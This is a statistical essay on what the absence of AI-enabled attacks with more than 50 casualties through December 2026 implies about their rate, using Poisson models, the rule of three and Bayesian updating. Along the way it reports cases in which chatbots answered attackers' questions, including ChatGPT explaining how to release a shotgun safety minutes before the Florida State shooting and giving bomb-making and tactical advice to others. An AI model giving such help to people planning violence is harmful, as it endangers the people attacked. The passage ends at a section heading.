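# Statistical Inference from Zero Observed AI-Enabled Mass-Casualty Attacks

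## The attacks being counted and the statistics of rare events

An AI-enabled mass-casualty attack is a deliberate attack that kills or seriously injures many people and that help from an AI system made possible, more likely or deadlier. The worry is mostly that a chatbot might give someone who wants to kill many people the skill they lack to make a pathogen, a nerve agent or a large bomb. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Between then and December 2026, no known attack both killed or seriously injured more than 50 people and demonstrably benefited from AI help.

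A count of zero is strong evidence against high rates of attack and hardly any evidence against low ones. People who find this run of zeros reassuring can therefore be partly right, and so can those who think it is roughly what anyone would see even if the danger were serious. Fairly simple statistics can show where "high" ends and "low" begins, but they require a count, which depends on decisions about casualties, how much the AI system contributed, and whether the attack would have gone differently without it.

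### How many casualties, and how much help

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models enacted on September 29, 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" in a way that works well as a starting point for deciding which attacks to count. In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, the term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model would "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The law defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations.

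New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025. A comparison published that month by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), put the state's threshold at 100 deaths and California's at 50. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed an amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill, S. 8828 of the New York State Senate, replaces the earlier text with a threshold of "more than fifty people." *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that the two states now share one definition of catastrophic risk. Both statutes also count serious injuries, which the December comparison left out, so an attack that killed 10 people and seriously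 injured 41 would meet the threshold.

Besides the number, the legal definition requires that the model gave expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. A truck bomb of ordinary explosives, built by a person on a chatbot's advice, meets none of these conditions, however many people it kills. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion piece on AI and terrorism, argues that conventional attacks are the most likely way AI will help terrorists kill. It compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed 5, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168, and attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which a chatbot can assist with. An AI-assisted repeat of Oklahoma City would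 leave the count under either statute at zero. For a question about mass-casualty attacks in general, it makes more sense to use the legislators' number without their restriction on weapons.

How much AI help makes an attack AI-enabled is harder to define. The weakest condition is that the attacker had used a chatbot at some point. A stronger one is that the attacker asked it about the attack, and a stronger one still is that the answers went into the plan or the weapon. The strongest is that without the AI system the attack would have failed, killed fewer people or never started. Researchers call the increase in an attacker's chance of success from AI help "uplift", which is always measured against what the same person would have managed with a search engine and a manual.

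Nobody can observe that comparison. Both statutes deal with this difficulty by excluding any risk that comes from information publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form. That rule may suit a law about developers' duties, but it is too strict for a statistical count, since an AI can save an attacker weeks or prevent a fatal mistake by supplying information that anyone could in principle find. The definition at the head of this section ("possible, likelier or deadlier") has no such exclusion, but it still requires evidence that AI made a difference, and that evidence is rare. Some of the zeros under a causal definition may therefore result from the difficulty of proving that AI helped, not from an absence of help.

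### The record as of December 2026

Several violent attacks have involved chatbots. In January 2025, a suicidal military veteran blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas; the attacker was the only person to die. According to an April 2026 investigation by the magazine Mother Jones, the veteran had used ChatGPT for feedback on explosives and on evading surveillance. Breaking Defense notes that law enforcement described the case as the first known use of ChatGPT to build an explosive device. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given information already public on the internet, along with warnings. Nobody disputes that ChatGPT answered the attacker's questions, but no public evidence settles whether those answers were needed to build the bomb.

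The best-documented case is the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people and injured six, because a local television station, WCTV, obtained the accused's conversations with ChatGPT. The accused asked when the student union would be busiest and, three minutes before the firing began, how to release the safety on a shotgun. ChatGPT answered the second question in detail. Of all the cases, this is the one where it is easiest to imagine the answer mattering, because a person who cannot release the safety cannot shoot. But the same instruction is in any owner's manual, and the accused might have worked it out by hand. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI. Newsradio 95 WXTK's *AI Report* (2026) covers the suit and a report by Everytown for Gun Safety, which cites the shooting to support its claim that chatbots are making mass shootings worse. The suit alleges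 that ChatGPT aided the violence, but it does not establish that the attack would have failed without it.

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia: two family members at home, then five children and an educator at a school. OpenAI's automated review had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June for scenarios involving gun violence. Staff debated whether to tell the police, but company leaders decided that the case fell short of a "credible and imminent" risk, and the company banned the account. It discovered a second account only after the killings. When Mother Jones reported on the case in April, nobody had published the June conversations, and it was unclear how the attacker had used the second account. The public argument has been largely about a missed warning, which is a separate issue from uplift. Nothing public shows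 that the chatbot supplied a plan, a skill or a weapon.

The deadliest of these attacks, which gets less attention in North America, was a car bombing near the Red Fort in Delhi on November 10, 2025. It killed 11 people and injured 29, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Red Fort Blast*. India's National Investigation Agency filed charges against ten people in May 2026. The agency alleges that one of them, a bomb maker named Jasir Bilal Wani, learned about bomb designs, rockets and the proportions of explosive mixtures from YouTube and ChatGPT, according to The Week's *Were ChatGPT, YouTube used for Delhi Red Fort blast?* (2026). India TV's *Red Fort blast accused used AI platforms for terror engineering* (2026) connects the alleged misuse to a rocket-borne device that the group tested in a forest in Kashmir, not to the car bomb. Knowledge of mixtures might have helped with both weapons, but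 a link between ChatGPT's answers and the car bomb remains unproven.

OECD's *AI Misused for Terror Engineering in Delhi Red Fort Blast* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, nevertheless states that the misuse of AI contributed "directly" to the blast. The entry is a machine-written summary, and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, does not present it as its official view. Anyone who counted AI-enabled attacks from such entries would get a different total from someone who counted them from the charges.

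There are also smaller attacks and unsuccessful plots. A boy in Finland who stabbed three girls at his school in May 2025 had sent ChatGPT hundreds of queries over nearly four months, on topics including stabbing tactics and concealing evidence. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova, 2026), an analysis for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, examines twelve violent plots in which chatbots played a supporting role. It opens with a Montreal teenager whom police arrested in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with the help of AI.

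In September 2026 Anthropic reported that people had used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" and for cyberattacks and surveillance. According to Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (2026), the company said it had disrupted every operation it described, including one that involved a grant application for research on the chikungunya virus.

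The evidence hardest to reconcile with a count of zero comes from northeast Nigeria, where Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed former members of Boko Haram, one of the world's most lethal terrorist groups. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that the study drew on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people, who described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other systems for weapons support, tactical planning and reviews after missions. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), former members say the group began using AI years ago. A group that kills on this scale and routinely asks chatbots for tactical advice could well have carried out an attack with more than 50 casualties in which the advice helped. Interviews can establish that fighters used the tools and thought them useful, but are poorly suited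 to determining how many victims of a given raid would otherwise have lived.

Specialists still write as if the first major AI-enabled attack lies ahead. Two papers from 2026 do so, though they differ in how worried they are. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October by Harvard's Belfer Center, Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI help may happen. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, published in a counterterrorism journal in May, judged that many of the anticipated threats "remain hypothetical".

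### When the count is zero

Put together, these cases give quite different totals depending on the rule for counting them.

| What counts, November 2022 to December 2026 | Count | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker or accomplice had used a chatbot in connection with violence; any number of casualties | At least 5 | Las Vegas, Florida State, Finland, Red Fort, Tumbler Ridge |
| The same, with at least 4 people killed | At least 2 | Red Fort, Tumbler Ridge |
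| The same, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | 0 identified | Boko Haram's attacks leave this open |
| Public evidence that AI help made a difference; any number of casualties | 0 clear cases | Florida State is arguable |
| Public evidence that AI help made a difference; more than 50 killed or seriously injured | 0 | None |

The zero in the last row is the one worth analyzing. It also holds for every higher threshold, since an attack that killed 100,000 people would have counted at the threshold of 50 too. The count in the second row is not zero, so the claim that "AI has never been involved in a mass killing" is false.

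Choosing the definition of an attack after looking at the cases ruins the inference. Suppose an analyst in October 2025 defines the event as ten or more deaths with a chatbot used somewhere in the preparation, and finds none. Then the Red Fort bombing happens, followed half a year later by the allegation about ChatGPT. If the analyst now raises the threshold to 50 deaths, the count returns to zero, and raising it again after each new attack would keep it there. This procedure produces a zero whether attacks are rare or common, so the zero is no evidence for either. An alarmed writer who lowers the threshold to eight deaths the day after Tumbler Ridge makes the same mistake in the other direction.

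The remedy is to fix the definition before the data arrive, as Casper and colleagues try to do with their predictions. It is too late to do this properly for the past four years, but borrowing a number from a statute is a partial substitute. California enacted its threshold six weeks before the Red Fort bombing and four months before Tumbler Ridge, so it could not have chosen the number to exclude them. New York's change from 100 to 50 does not affect the count, because no known case falls between the two. The requirement that AI made a difference is more open to suspicion, because it leaves room for judgment about each case after the fact. However, the casualty threshold alone excludes all five named attacks, so no one has to decide what ChatGPT contributed to them.

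### The Poisson model

The standard model for counts of rare events takes its name from the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson. It has one unknown, the rate λ, which is the expected number of attacks per year. If T is the number of years of observation, the chance of seeing exactly k attacks is

P(k attacks) = e^(−λT) × (λT)^k / k!

and for k = 0 this shrinks to e^(−λT).

The formula is easier to understand if time is divided into days. Two attacks in four years, the count in the table's second row, gives an estimated rate of 0.5 a year. Suppose that attacks with more than 50 casualties and real AI help came at the same rate. The chance of one on any given day would be 0.5/365.25, or about 0.00137. The chance of 1,461 days in a row without an attack would be (1 − 0.00137)^1461, which is about 13.5%, or one in seven. As the intervals get shorter, the result approaches e^(−0.5 × 4) =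 e^(−2), which is also about 13.5%. The most likely outcomes would be one attack and two attacks, at 27.1% each. Four years without an attack would be lucky, but not astonishing.

Much lower rates make silence almost certain. At a rate of 0.015 a year, which is an annual risk of about 1.5%, the chance of no attack in four years is e^(−0.06), or 94.2%. At 0.003 a year, an annual risk of about 0.3%, it is 98.8%. (A rate and an annual risk are not quite the same thing. The chance of at least one attack in a year is 1 − e^(−λ), which comes to 39.3% for a rate of 0.5. For rates as small as 0.015 the two are so close that the difference can be ignored.)

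The model assumes that the rate is constant, that one attack makes the next neither more nor less likely, and that every attack is counted. None of these assumptions is obviously true here. The models on sale in December 2026 are far more capable than the ChatGPT of November 2022, and a rate that averages the two periods may describe neither. Attacks may not be independent, since mass shooters imitate earlier mass shooters. If attacks come in clusters, long periods without an attack are more common for the same average rate, and the 13.5% is too low. The count may also be incomplete, because most conversations with chatbots are visible only to the companies that run them, and the Nigerian interviews suggest how much can go on before outsiders hear of it. The model is still the right place to start, because one can work out how each of these failures shifts the answer.

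### Two ways of reasoning from a silence

Each percentage so far is the probability of observing no attacks, assuming a particular rate. People want to know the reverse, which is what the absence of observed attacks implies about the rate. Statisticians have two main ways to infer a rate from the record, and much of the disagreement about what four years without an observed attack mean comes from mixing them up.

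Bayesian inference starts with a prior, the probabilities someone assigns to the possible attack rates before taking the record into account. Suppose that only two rates are possible, 0.5 and 0.015 attacks a year, and that the prior gives each 50%. Updating the prior requires the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the record under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Four years without an attack have a probability of 94.2% under the lower rate and 13.5% under the higher, so the ratio is about 7 in favor of the lower rate. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 1 by this ratio gives odds of about 7 to 1. The posterior, the probability after taking the record into account, is therefore about 87% for the lower rate and 13% for the higher.

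The same four years without an attack, counted from November 2022, barely distinguish an annual rate of 0.015 from one of 0.003. The probability of zero attacks is 98.8% under the lower rate and 94.2% under the higher. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.05, which raises a 50% prior for the lower rate to 51.2%. If the analyst always redraws the threshold above the worst known case, zero attacks has a probability of 100% under every rate. The ratio is then exactly 1, and the posterior equals the prior.

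The frequentist method doesn't use a prior. It rejects any attack rate that would make the observed run of years without an attack too improbable, commonly below 5%. A rate of one attack a year is rejected because the chance of four years without an attack would be e^(−4), or 1.8%. A rate of 0.5 is not rejected, since the chance would be 13.5%. The highest rate that is not rejected is the 95% upper bound. For zero events, this bound is roughly three divided by the number of years (the "rule of three"), or about 0.75 attacks a year here.

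The 95% describes how reliable the method is. Whatever the true rate is, bounds calculated this way will be above it at least 95% of the time. This does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.75. A probability for the rate itself requires a prior, so two people who accept the same record and calculate the same bound can assign different probabilities to a rate below it. Suppose the first person was certain from the start that the rate was either 0.003 or 0.015 attacks a year. For that person, the probability that the rate is below 0.75 is 100%, both before and after the four years without an attack. Suppose the second person began with a 90% belief in a rate of one attack a year and a 10% belief in 0.015. After four years without an attack, that person should still put about 15% on one attack a year, and therefore about 85% on a rate below the bound.

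## The highest attack rate that zero events leave open

The usual formula for a margin of error fails when no events have been observed. For a count of y events, the textbook 95% interval runs from y − 1.96√y to y + 1.96√y. This gives a reasonable range of about 19 to 41 for thirty events, but a range of 0 to 0 for zero events, which would mean that four years without an AI-enabled attack proved such attacks cannot happen. Jovanovic and Zalenski (1997), in *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals when the number of observed events is small or zero*, warned doctors about this problem and recommended using exact probabilities instead. The 95% upper bound is then the rate at which the probability of observing zero events is 5%.

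### Two derivations of the rule of three

Some events can happen only at separate opportunities, such as surgical operations. If each of n operations independently has a probability p of going wrong, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, gets from here to the rule of three by taking logarithms of both sides. This gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

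Attacks have no fixed list of opportunities, so it is more natural to work with time. In the Poisson model the chance of no attack in T years is e^(−λT), and the bound solves

e^(−λT) = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives λT = 2.996, so λ is about 3/T. The only approximation is rounding 2.996 to 3. For four years, the bound is about 0.75 attacks a year.

The two derivations agree as long as the trials are short. If each of the 1,461 days counts as a trial, the bound is 3/1,461, or 0.00205 a day, which is again 0.75 a year. If each year counts as one trial, the shortcut fails, giving 3/4, or a 75% chance of at least one attack in any given year, while the exact formula gives 52.7%. The Poisson calculation also gives 52.7% when its bound of 0.75 attacks a year is converted to an annual risk. A rate and an annual risk differ widely when attacks are this frequent.

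*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) gives the bound for any confidence level, with −ln(α) in place of the 3, where α is the chance of error the analyst accepts.

| Confidence level | Constant | Upper bound after four years without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, one-sided | 2.3 | 0.58 a year |
| 95%, one-sided | 3.0 | 0.75 a year |
| 99%, one-sided | 4.6 | 1.15 a year |
| 95%, two-sided | 3.7 | 0.92 a year |

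The last row often causes confusion. A two-sided interval has a lower limit as well as an upper one, and statisticians by convention allow each limit half of the 5% chance of error. The upper limit then solves e^(−λT) = 0.025, and the constant is 3.7. With zero events the lower limit is zero, and no rate can be negative, so the half reserved for that limit goes unused. McGill University's lecture notes *intensity rates* (2022) list 3.69 as the upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval and 3.00 as that of the two-sided 90% interval. Upper limits of 0.92 and 0.75 attacks per year for the same four years therefore differ only because they follow different conventions.

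### Zero numerators in medicine

"If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", published by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1983, made the rule famous. The article was about "zero numerators", results of the form 0/n. Doctors kept seeing such results and did not know how to interpret them, although the mathematics was much older. The McGill notes trace exact limits for Poisson counts to papers by Fisher in 1935 and Garwood in 1936.

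*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells the article's main example. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom had the reaction. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. The report doesn't show that the new agent is safer, because an agent with the same risk as the old one would have a 78% chance of causing no reactions in 167 patients.

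Surgeons were making this mistake in the 1990s, according to *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995). As keyhole surgery boomed, some surgeons reported series of operations with no deaths or even complications. Eypasch and colleagues examined well-known published series of appendix and gallbladder removals that reported no major blood vessel injuries leading to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the upper bound on the risk of such an injury ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100. By the rule of three, the second figure corresponds to only about 25 patients. Eypasch and colleagues called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend an operation as the "method of choice" based on one such study. They also noted that a small series has a higher upper bound than a large one even if its patients were in no greater danger.

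The shortcut 3/n is somewhat too high in small samples. In 1997, Jovanovic and Levy derived a Bayesian variant, 3/(n + 1), which changes the bound for the 167 patients only from 1.80% to 1.79%. In a letter about the article by Winkler and colleagues, printed in Browne and Eddings (2002), *Comments by Browne and Eddings and Reply*, Browne calculated that 3/n is at least 20% too high for fewer than nine trials and 7.8% too high for 20. Browne proposed 3/(n + 1.7) for people without a computer at hand. The letter gave the exact formula incorrectly, with 0.95 in place of 0.05, as the reply noted. These corrections don't matter for the attack rate, because one can divide four years into as many short trials as one likes.

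### What four years rule out

If the rate has been constant since November 2022, the record is strong evidence against a rate of one or more attacks a year. At one attack every three months, the chance of four years without an attack would have been about one in nine million. A forecaster who predicted in 2022 that chatbots would soon lead to an attack with more than 50 casualties every year has done badly.

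The 95% bound of 0.75 attacks a year leaves a wide range of lower rates open. At a rate of 0.25, or one attack every four years on average, a four-year period would pass without an attack 37% of the time. The bound is 50 times as high as a rate of 0.015 a year and 250 times as high as a rate of 0.003. It excludes neither a rate of 0.7, which would bring an average of seven attacks in the next decade, nor a rate of 0.003, at which the average wait for one attack would be more than three centuries.

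Even the claim about one attack a year holds only for the average rate over the whole period. When the rate changes, the chance of zero events depends on that average, so the rate in December 2026 could be above the upper bound of 0.75. For example, if the rate rose linearly from zero as models improved, an average of 0.7 attacks a year would mean a rate of 1.4 by the end, which the record does not exclude at the 95% level.

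The bound also assumes that the count of zero is correct. Boko Haram has used chatbots, so one of its raids might belong in the count. With one event, the constant in the McGill table rises from 3.00 to 4.74, and the bound after four years rises from 0.75 to about 1.2 attacks a year.

The rule of three is too optimistic when an analyst watches many kinds of event and applies it separately to each kind that has not happened, because among so many kinds a few fairly common ones will be missing by luck. Painsky's example is a report on cancer in New Zealand, which recorded 58 new cases among Maori women under 30 in 2006. Of the 75 types of cancer the report distinguished, 38 did not appear. The simple correction is to divide the permitted 5% error by the number of types. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential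 sampling design*, warn that this number must include the types that did appear. Someone who followed ten kinds of AI-related disaster and reported only on the empty categories would need a bound of ln(10/0.05)/4, or about 1.3 a year, for each one instead of 0.75.

### Why the bound is not an estimate

No asteroid destroyed a city between November 2022 and December 2026, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.75 destroyed cities a year, the same bound as for AI-enabled attacks. Both bounds come entirely from the length of the record. They don't estimate the danger in either case, because they use no information about asteroids, or about chatbots, pathogens and the people who might want to use them.

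The physicist Adrian Kent made the distinction between a bound and an estimate central to a dispute about a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that its collisions would create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would fuse with ordinary matter in a runaway reaction and eventually consume the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years, and the Moon was still there. According to Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, one group used the observed rate of exploding stars to put the probability of a fast catastrophe below 2 in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years of operation.

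The group then described running the collider for 500 million years as safe, but Kent points out that this does not follow. That period contains 50 million ten-year runs. If the risk per run equaled the bound, the expected number of catastrophes would be one, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%. The physicists had shown only that the Earth would probably not be destroyed early in that period.

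Kent writes that a negative result of this kind "tells us nothing about the actual value of the risk". This is a little too strong, because an empty record does favor lower rates over higher ones, though only slightly among rates that are already low. But Kent proposes a good practical test, which is to ask whether going ahead would still be acceptable if the risk were exactly equal to the bound. If it would not, the bound alone is not enough reassurance, although it may still support a case for safety alongside other arguments. The collider's bound, multiplied by a world population of 6 billion, allowed for an expected 120 deaths, and Kent thought that nobody would have authorized an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

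The four-year bound on AI-enabled attacks easily fails this test. A rate of 0.75 a year would mean three attacks every four years, each with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and no government would accept that in exchange for having chatbots. The count of attacks that killed 100,000 people is also zero, so the rule gives the same bound of 0.75 a year for them, which would mean an average of 75,000 deaths a year. The absence of attacks therefore cannot show by itself that present safeguards are good enough. Failing Kent's test is not evidence that they are inadequate either, because the true rate could be a thousandth of the bound.

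People sometimes use the bound as an estimate anyway, because they would rather be too pessimistic than too optimistic. Winkler and colleagues show that this can make them underestimate a risk. The newborn daughter of Smith, one of the coauthors, was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound of 3/13,000 as the rate of false alarms gives a probability below 2% that she was ill. Their own best estimate of that rate, based on what they knew about the test, gives 5.3%.

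The same could happen with attacks. Suppose that AI companies introduce a new safeguard in January 2027 and the next four years also pass without an attack. An analyst who took 0.75 attacks a year as the earlier rate would credit the safeguard with preventing three attacks. If the earlier rate was 0.015, the expected number of attacks in those four years without the safeguard was only 0.06.

### What the 95% refers to

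The 95% is the success rate of the method, but readers understandably take it as a probability for the risk itself, since Hanley and Lippman-Hand wrote that "we can be 95% confident" that the risk is at most 3/n. The success rate is also only a minimum, and Painsky notes that the rule reaches its stated error rate exactly at only one value. On a four-year record, the lowest upper bound the method can produce is 0.749, which it gives when there are zero events. The method therefore cannot fail if the true attack rate is below 0.749, and it fails just under 5% of the time if the true rate is slightly above 0.749.

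The misreading would be correct for someone who believed, before seeing any data, that a rate between 100 and 101 attacks a year was just as likely as a rate between 0 and 1, but few people believed that in 2022.

Eddings, in the other letter about the article by Winkler and colleagues, suggests a reading of the upper bound that requires no prior. Four years without an attack are certain if the rate is zero and have a probability of 1 in 20 if the rate is 0.749 a year. The record therefore supports a rate of zero over the upper bound by 20 to 1. An analyst who chooses a ratio of 8 to 1 gets a bound of 0.52 a year, and one who chooses 32 to 1 gets 0.87.

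### Zero observed and zero risk

Even people who should know better make the crude mistake of treating an empty record as proof of safety. Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, describe a Canadian broadcast in which a proponent of a gas pipeline called the safety of certain joints "absolute" because nobody had ever reported a failure there. Geer (2015), writing on computer security, says the public tends to answer warnings of a "Digital Pearl Harbor" by arguing that if one were likely, it would have happened by now, and that every day without one makes it more likely that it never will.

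Both halves of that answer are partly true. For AI-enabled attacks, "all that likely" means a rate of more than about 0.75 a year, and at such rates an attack would probably have happened by now. Each further day without an attack is also some evidence, but the next such day lowers the bound only from 0.7489 to 0.7484 attacks a year, and no finite number of days will lower it to zero.

### Quigley and Revie's alternative

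A hospital manager or a minister usually wants a best guess rather than an upper bound. The obvious estimate, events divided by trials, is useless here because it is zero. *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events* (Quigley and Revie, 2011) argues that the standard ways around this problem are "unduly pessimistic". A later article for clinicians, *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson), recommends 2/(5n) when n trials have produced no events, and the ordinary proportion when there has been at least one.

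They imagine a second record of the same length. The rule of three amounts to picking the rate at which this second record would have a 95% chance of containing more events than the first. Quigley and Revie instead choose the chance that makes the largest expected error as small as possible, which is about 33% under their formula when there are zero events. For the attacks, with T = 4 in place of n, the estimate is 0.1 a year, or one attack every ten years. Other formulas of this kind give similar numbers. Tim, a contributor to the statistics forum Cross Validated, lists one for constant failure rates that gives an estimate of a third of an event for the whole period, which would be 0.08 attacks a year.

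Quigley and colleagues also object that the rule's pessimism compounds when someone combines several risks. Suppose an analyst divides the attacks into biological, chemical, radiological, conventional and cyber, finds none of any kind in four years, and adds up the five upper bounds of 0.75 attacks a year. The total is 3.75. At that rate, the chance of four years without any attack would be about one in three million, so the sum is absurdly high as a bound on all attacks together. The analyst should instead apply the rule once to the combined count, which gives 0.75 again.

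This objection is sound, but it also applies to the proposed replacement. Five estimates of 0.1 add up to 0.5 attacks a year, while the same formula applied once to all attacks gives 0.1. The total still depends on how many categories the analyst divides attacks into, although the error is smaller in absolute terms.

The article's hospital examples reveal a more serious weakness. In one, 1 in 100 sepsis cases nationally ends in an avoidable death, and a hospital that has changed its procedures sees none in 50 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 6%, too high to show any improvement. The new formula gives 0.8%, which Quigley and colleagues take as a sign that the risk has fallen. But even if nothing had changed, the hospital would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no avoidable deaths in 50 patients. The formula gives a better rough guess than the rule of three, but it is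 a worse test of improvement because it always gives a figure below 1% once a hospital has treated more than 40 patients without such a death, whether or not its new procedures work.

An estimate of 0.1 attacks a year is still about 7 times as high as 0.015 and 33 times as high as 0.003. Like the upper bound, it depends only on the number of years observed, so the same formula would give a rate of one city destroyed by an asteroid every decade.

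## The case that the silence is reassuring

Some specialists are reassured by more than the four-year record. They point out that most earlier warnings about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction came to nothing, and that thousands of people may already have the skill for a biological attack but don't use it. These points make a better argument than the rule of three alone, which gives no reason to expect attacks to be rare.

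### Forecasts that came to nothing

The record is strong evidence against predictions of one AI-enabled attack a year, which implied only a 1.8% chance of four years without one. People who find the silence reassuring also doubt new warnings, because the earlier ones did not come true.

Their best-documented example comes from Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee. For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), he asked 132 experts on weapons and national security to estimate the chance of four kinds of attack somewhere in the world, and 85 answered. The last row of the table combines their answers as if the four risks were independent.

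| Kind of attack | Median, 5 years | Average, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Average, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| "Dirty bomb" affecting much of a city | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |
| At least one of these, if independent | 48% | 61% | 67% | 80% |

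Lugar's summary put the combined risk "as high as 50%" over five years and "as much as 70%" over ten. The survey never asked for a combined risk, so Lugar inferred the famous 50% figure himself. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, write that no combination of the averages or medians yields 50% and 70%. Compounding the medians in the table does come close, giving 48% and 67%, although Lugar had warned that the risks were not independent and could not simply be compounded.

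The number was soon reported without its context. A literature appendix by Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) lists a 2005 news post whose headline put the chance of a nuclear terrorist act in the next decade at 70%, more than twice the experts' average estimate for a nuclear attack.

None of the four kinds of attack had happened by 2024, according to Booker and colleagues. Milton Leitenberg, who had argued since the early 2000s that officials exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism, felt vindicated. In *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, Leitenberg (2018) judged the threat to be "very low for all four" types of weapon and described the government's bioterrorism exercises of 1998 to 2005 as ranging from "very highly exaggerated to hysterical". According to Leitenberg, the official threat assessments modeled how a high-quality agent would spread in the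 wind but didn't discuss who could have made it.

It is less clear how badly the experts did. An estimate of a 50% risk can be valid even if no attack happens, because it implies a 50% chance of none. A commenter on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) was therefore mistaken to say, after four years without an attack, that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the five-year estimates to be valid. The experts' average answer implied a 71% chance of a decade without a nuclear attack. The forecasts look worse when taken together, because the 70% ten-year risk of any attack that Lugar suggested implies a 30% chance of a decade without one.

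That should lower our trust in the experts somewhat. Suppose someone in 2005 thought the experts were equally likely to be right about the 70% or to be exaggerating tenfold, so that the true risk was 7%. A quiet decade had a 30% chance if they were right and a 93% chance if they were exaggerating, so the probability that they were right should fall from 50% to about 24%. Leitenberg complains of similar forecasts by Graham Allison and Gary Ackerman, but those failed over the same quiet decade, so they add little evidence that such experts are unreliable. Purely as an illustration, Booker and colleagues instead treated the spread of the experts' answers as a prior and updated it on the absence of attacks, which lowered the average five-year risk of a nuclear attack only from 16.4% to 12.8%.

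Whether the distrust should carry over to warnings about AI depends on why the earlier experts were wrong. The journalist Carl Bialik, whom Baxter and colleagues quote, argued in 2005 that arms experts have "a natural bias toward overstating risk", because a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. If that was the reason, it applies to many people who study AI risk. In *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), published in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, the national security analyst Peter Bergen dismisses the older alarms as hype but takes the new ones more seriously, because they come from the leaders of the AI industry and not from politicians. This is a weak reason, because a company head who warns that a product is dangerously capable is also advertising it, although the warning may bring unwelcome regulation.

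A forecast can also fail because people acted on it. Lugar wanted more money for securing weapons and materials, and his report credits a program he had helped create with the destruction of 6,624 Soviet warheads. Such work may explain some of the quiet since 2005. Nobody can say how much, so it would be unfair to treat all of the quiet as evidence that the experts were wrong.

Skeptics add that false alarms do harm. Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, argues that stories of technological doom helped distract the United States from Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s and that officials are repeating the mistake with AI. Bergen describes repeated classified CIA warnings about al-Qaeda in the spring and summer of 2001, which senior officials discounted because they were preoccupied with states such as Iraq. The officials believed the wrong warnings, and ignoring alarms in general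 would not have helped them.

The argument from failed forecasts is also limited because many warnings about AI carry no date. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as fearing that if many malicious people get an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". Four years without an attack cannot refute that, because they are evidence only against predictions that attacks would happen soon and often.

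### People who could attack and do not

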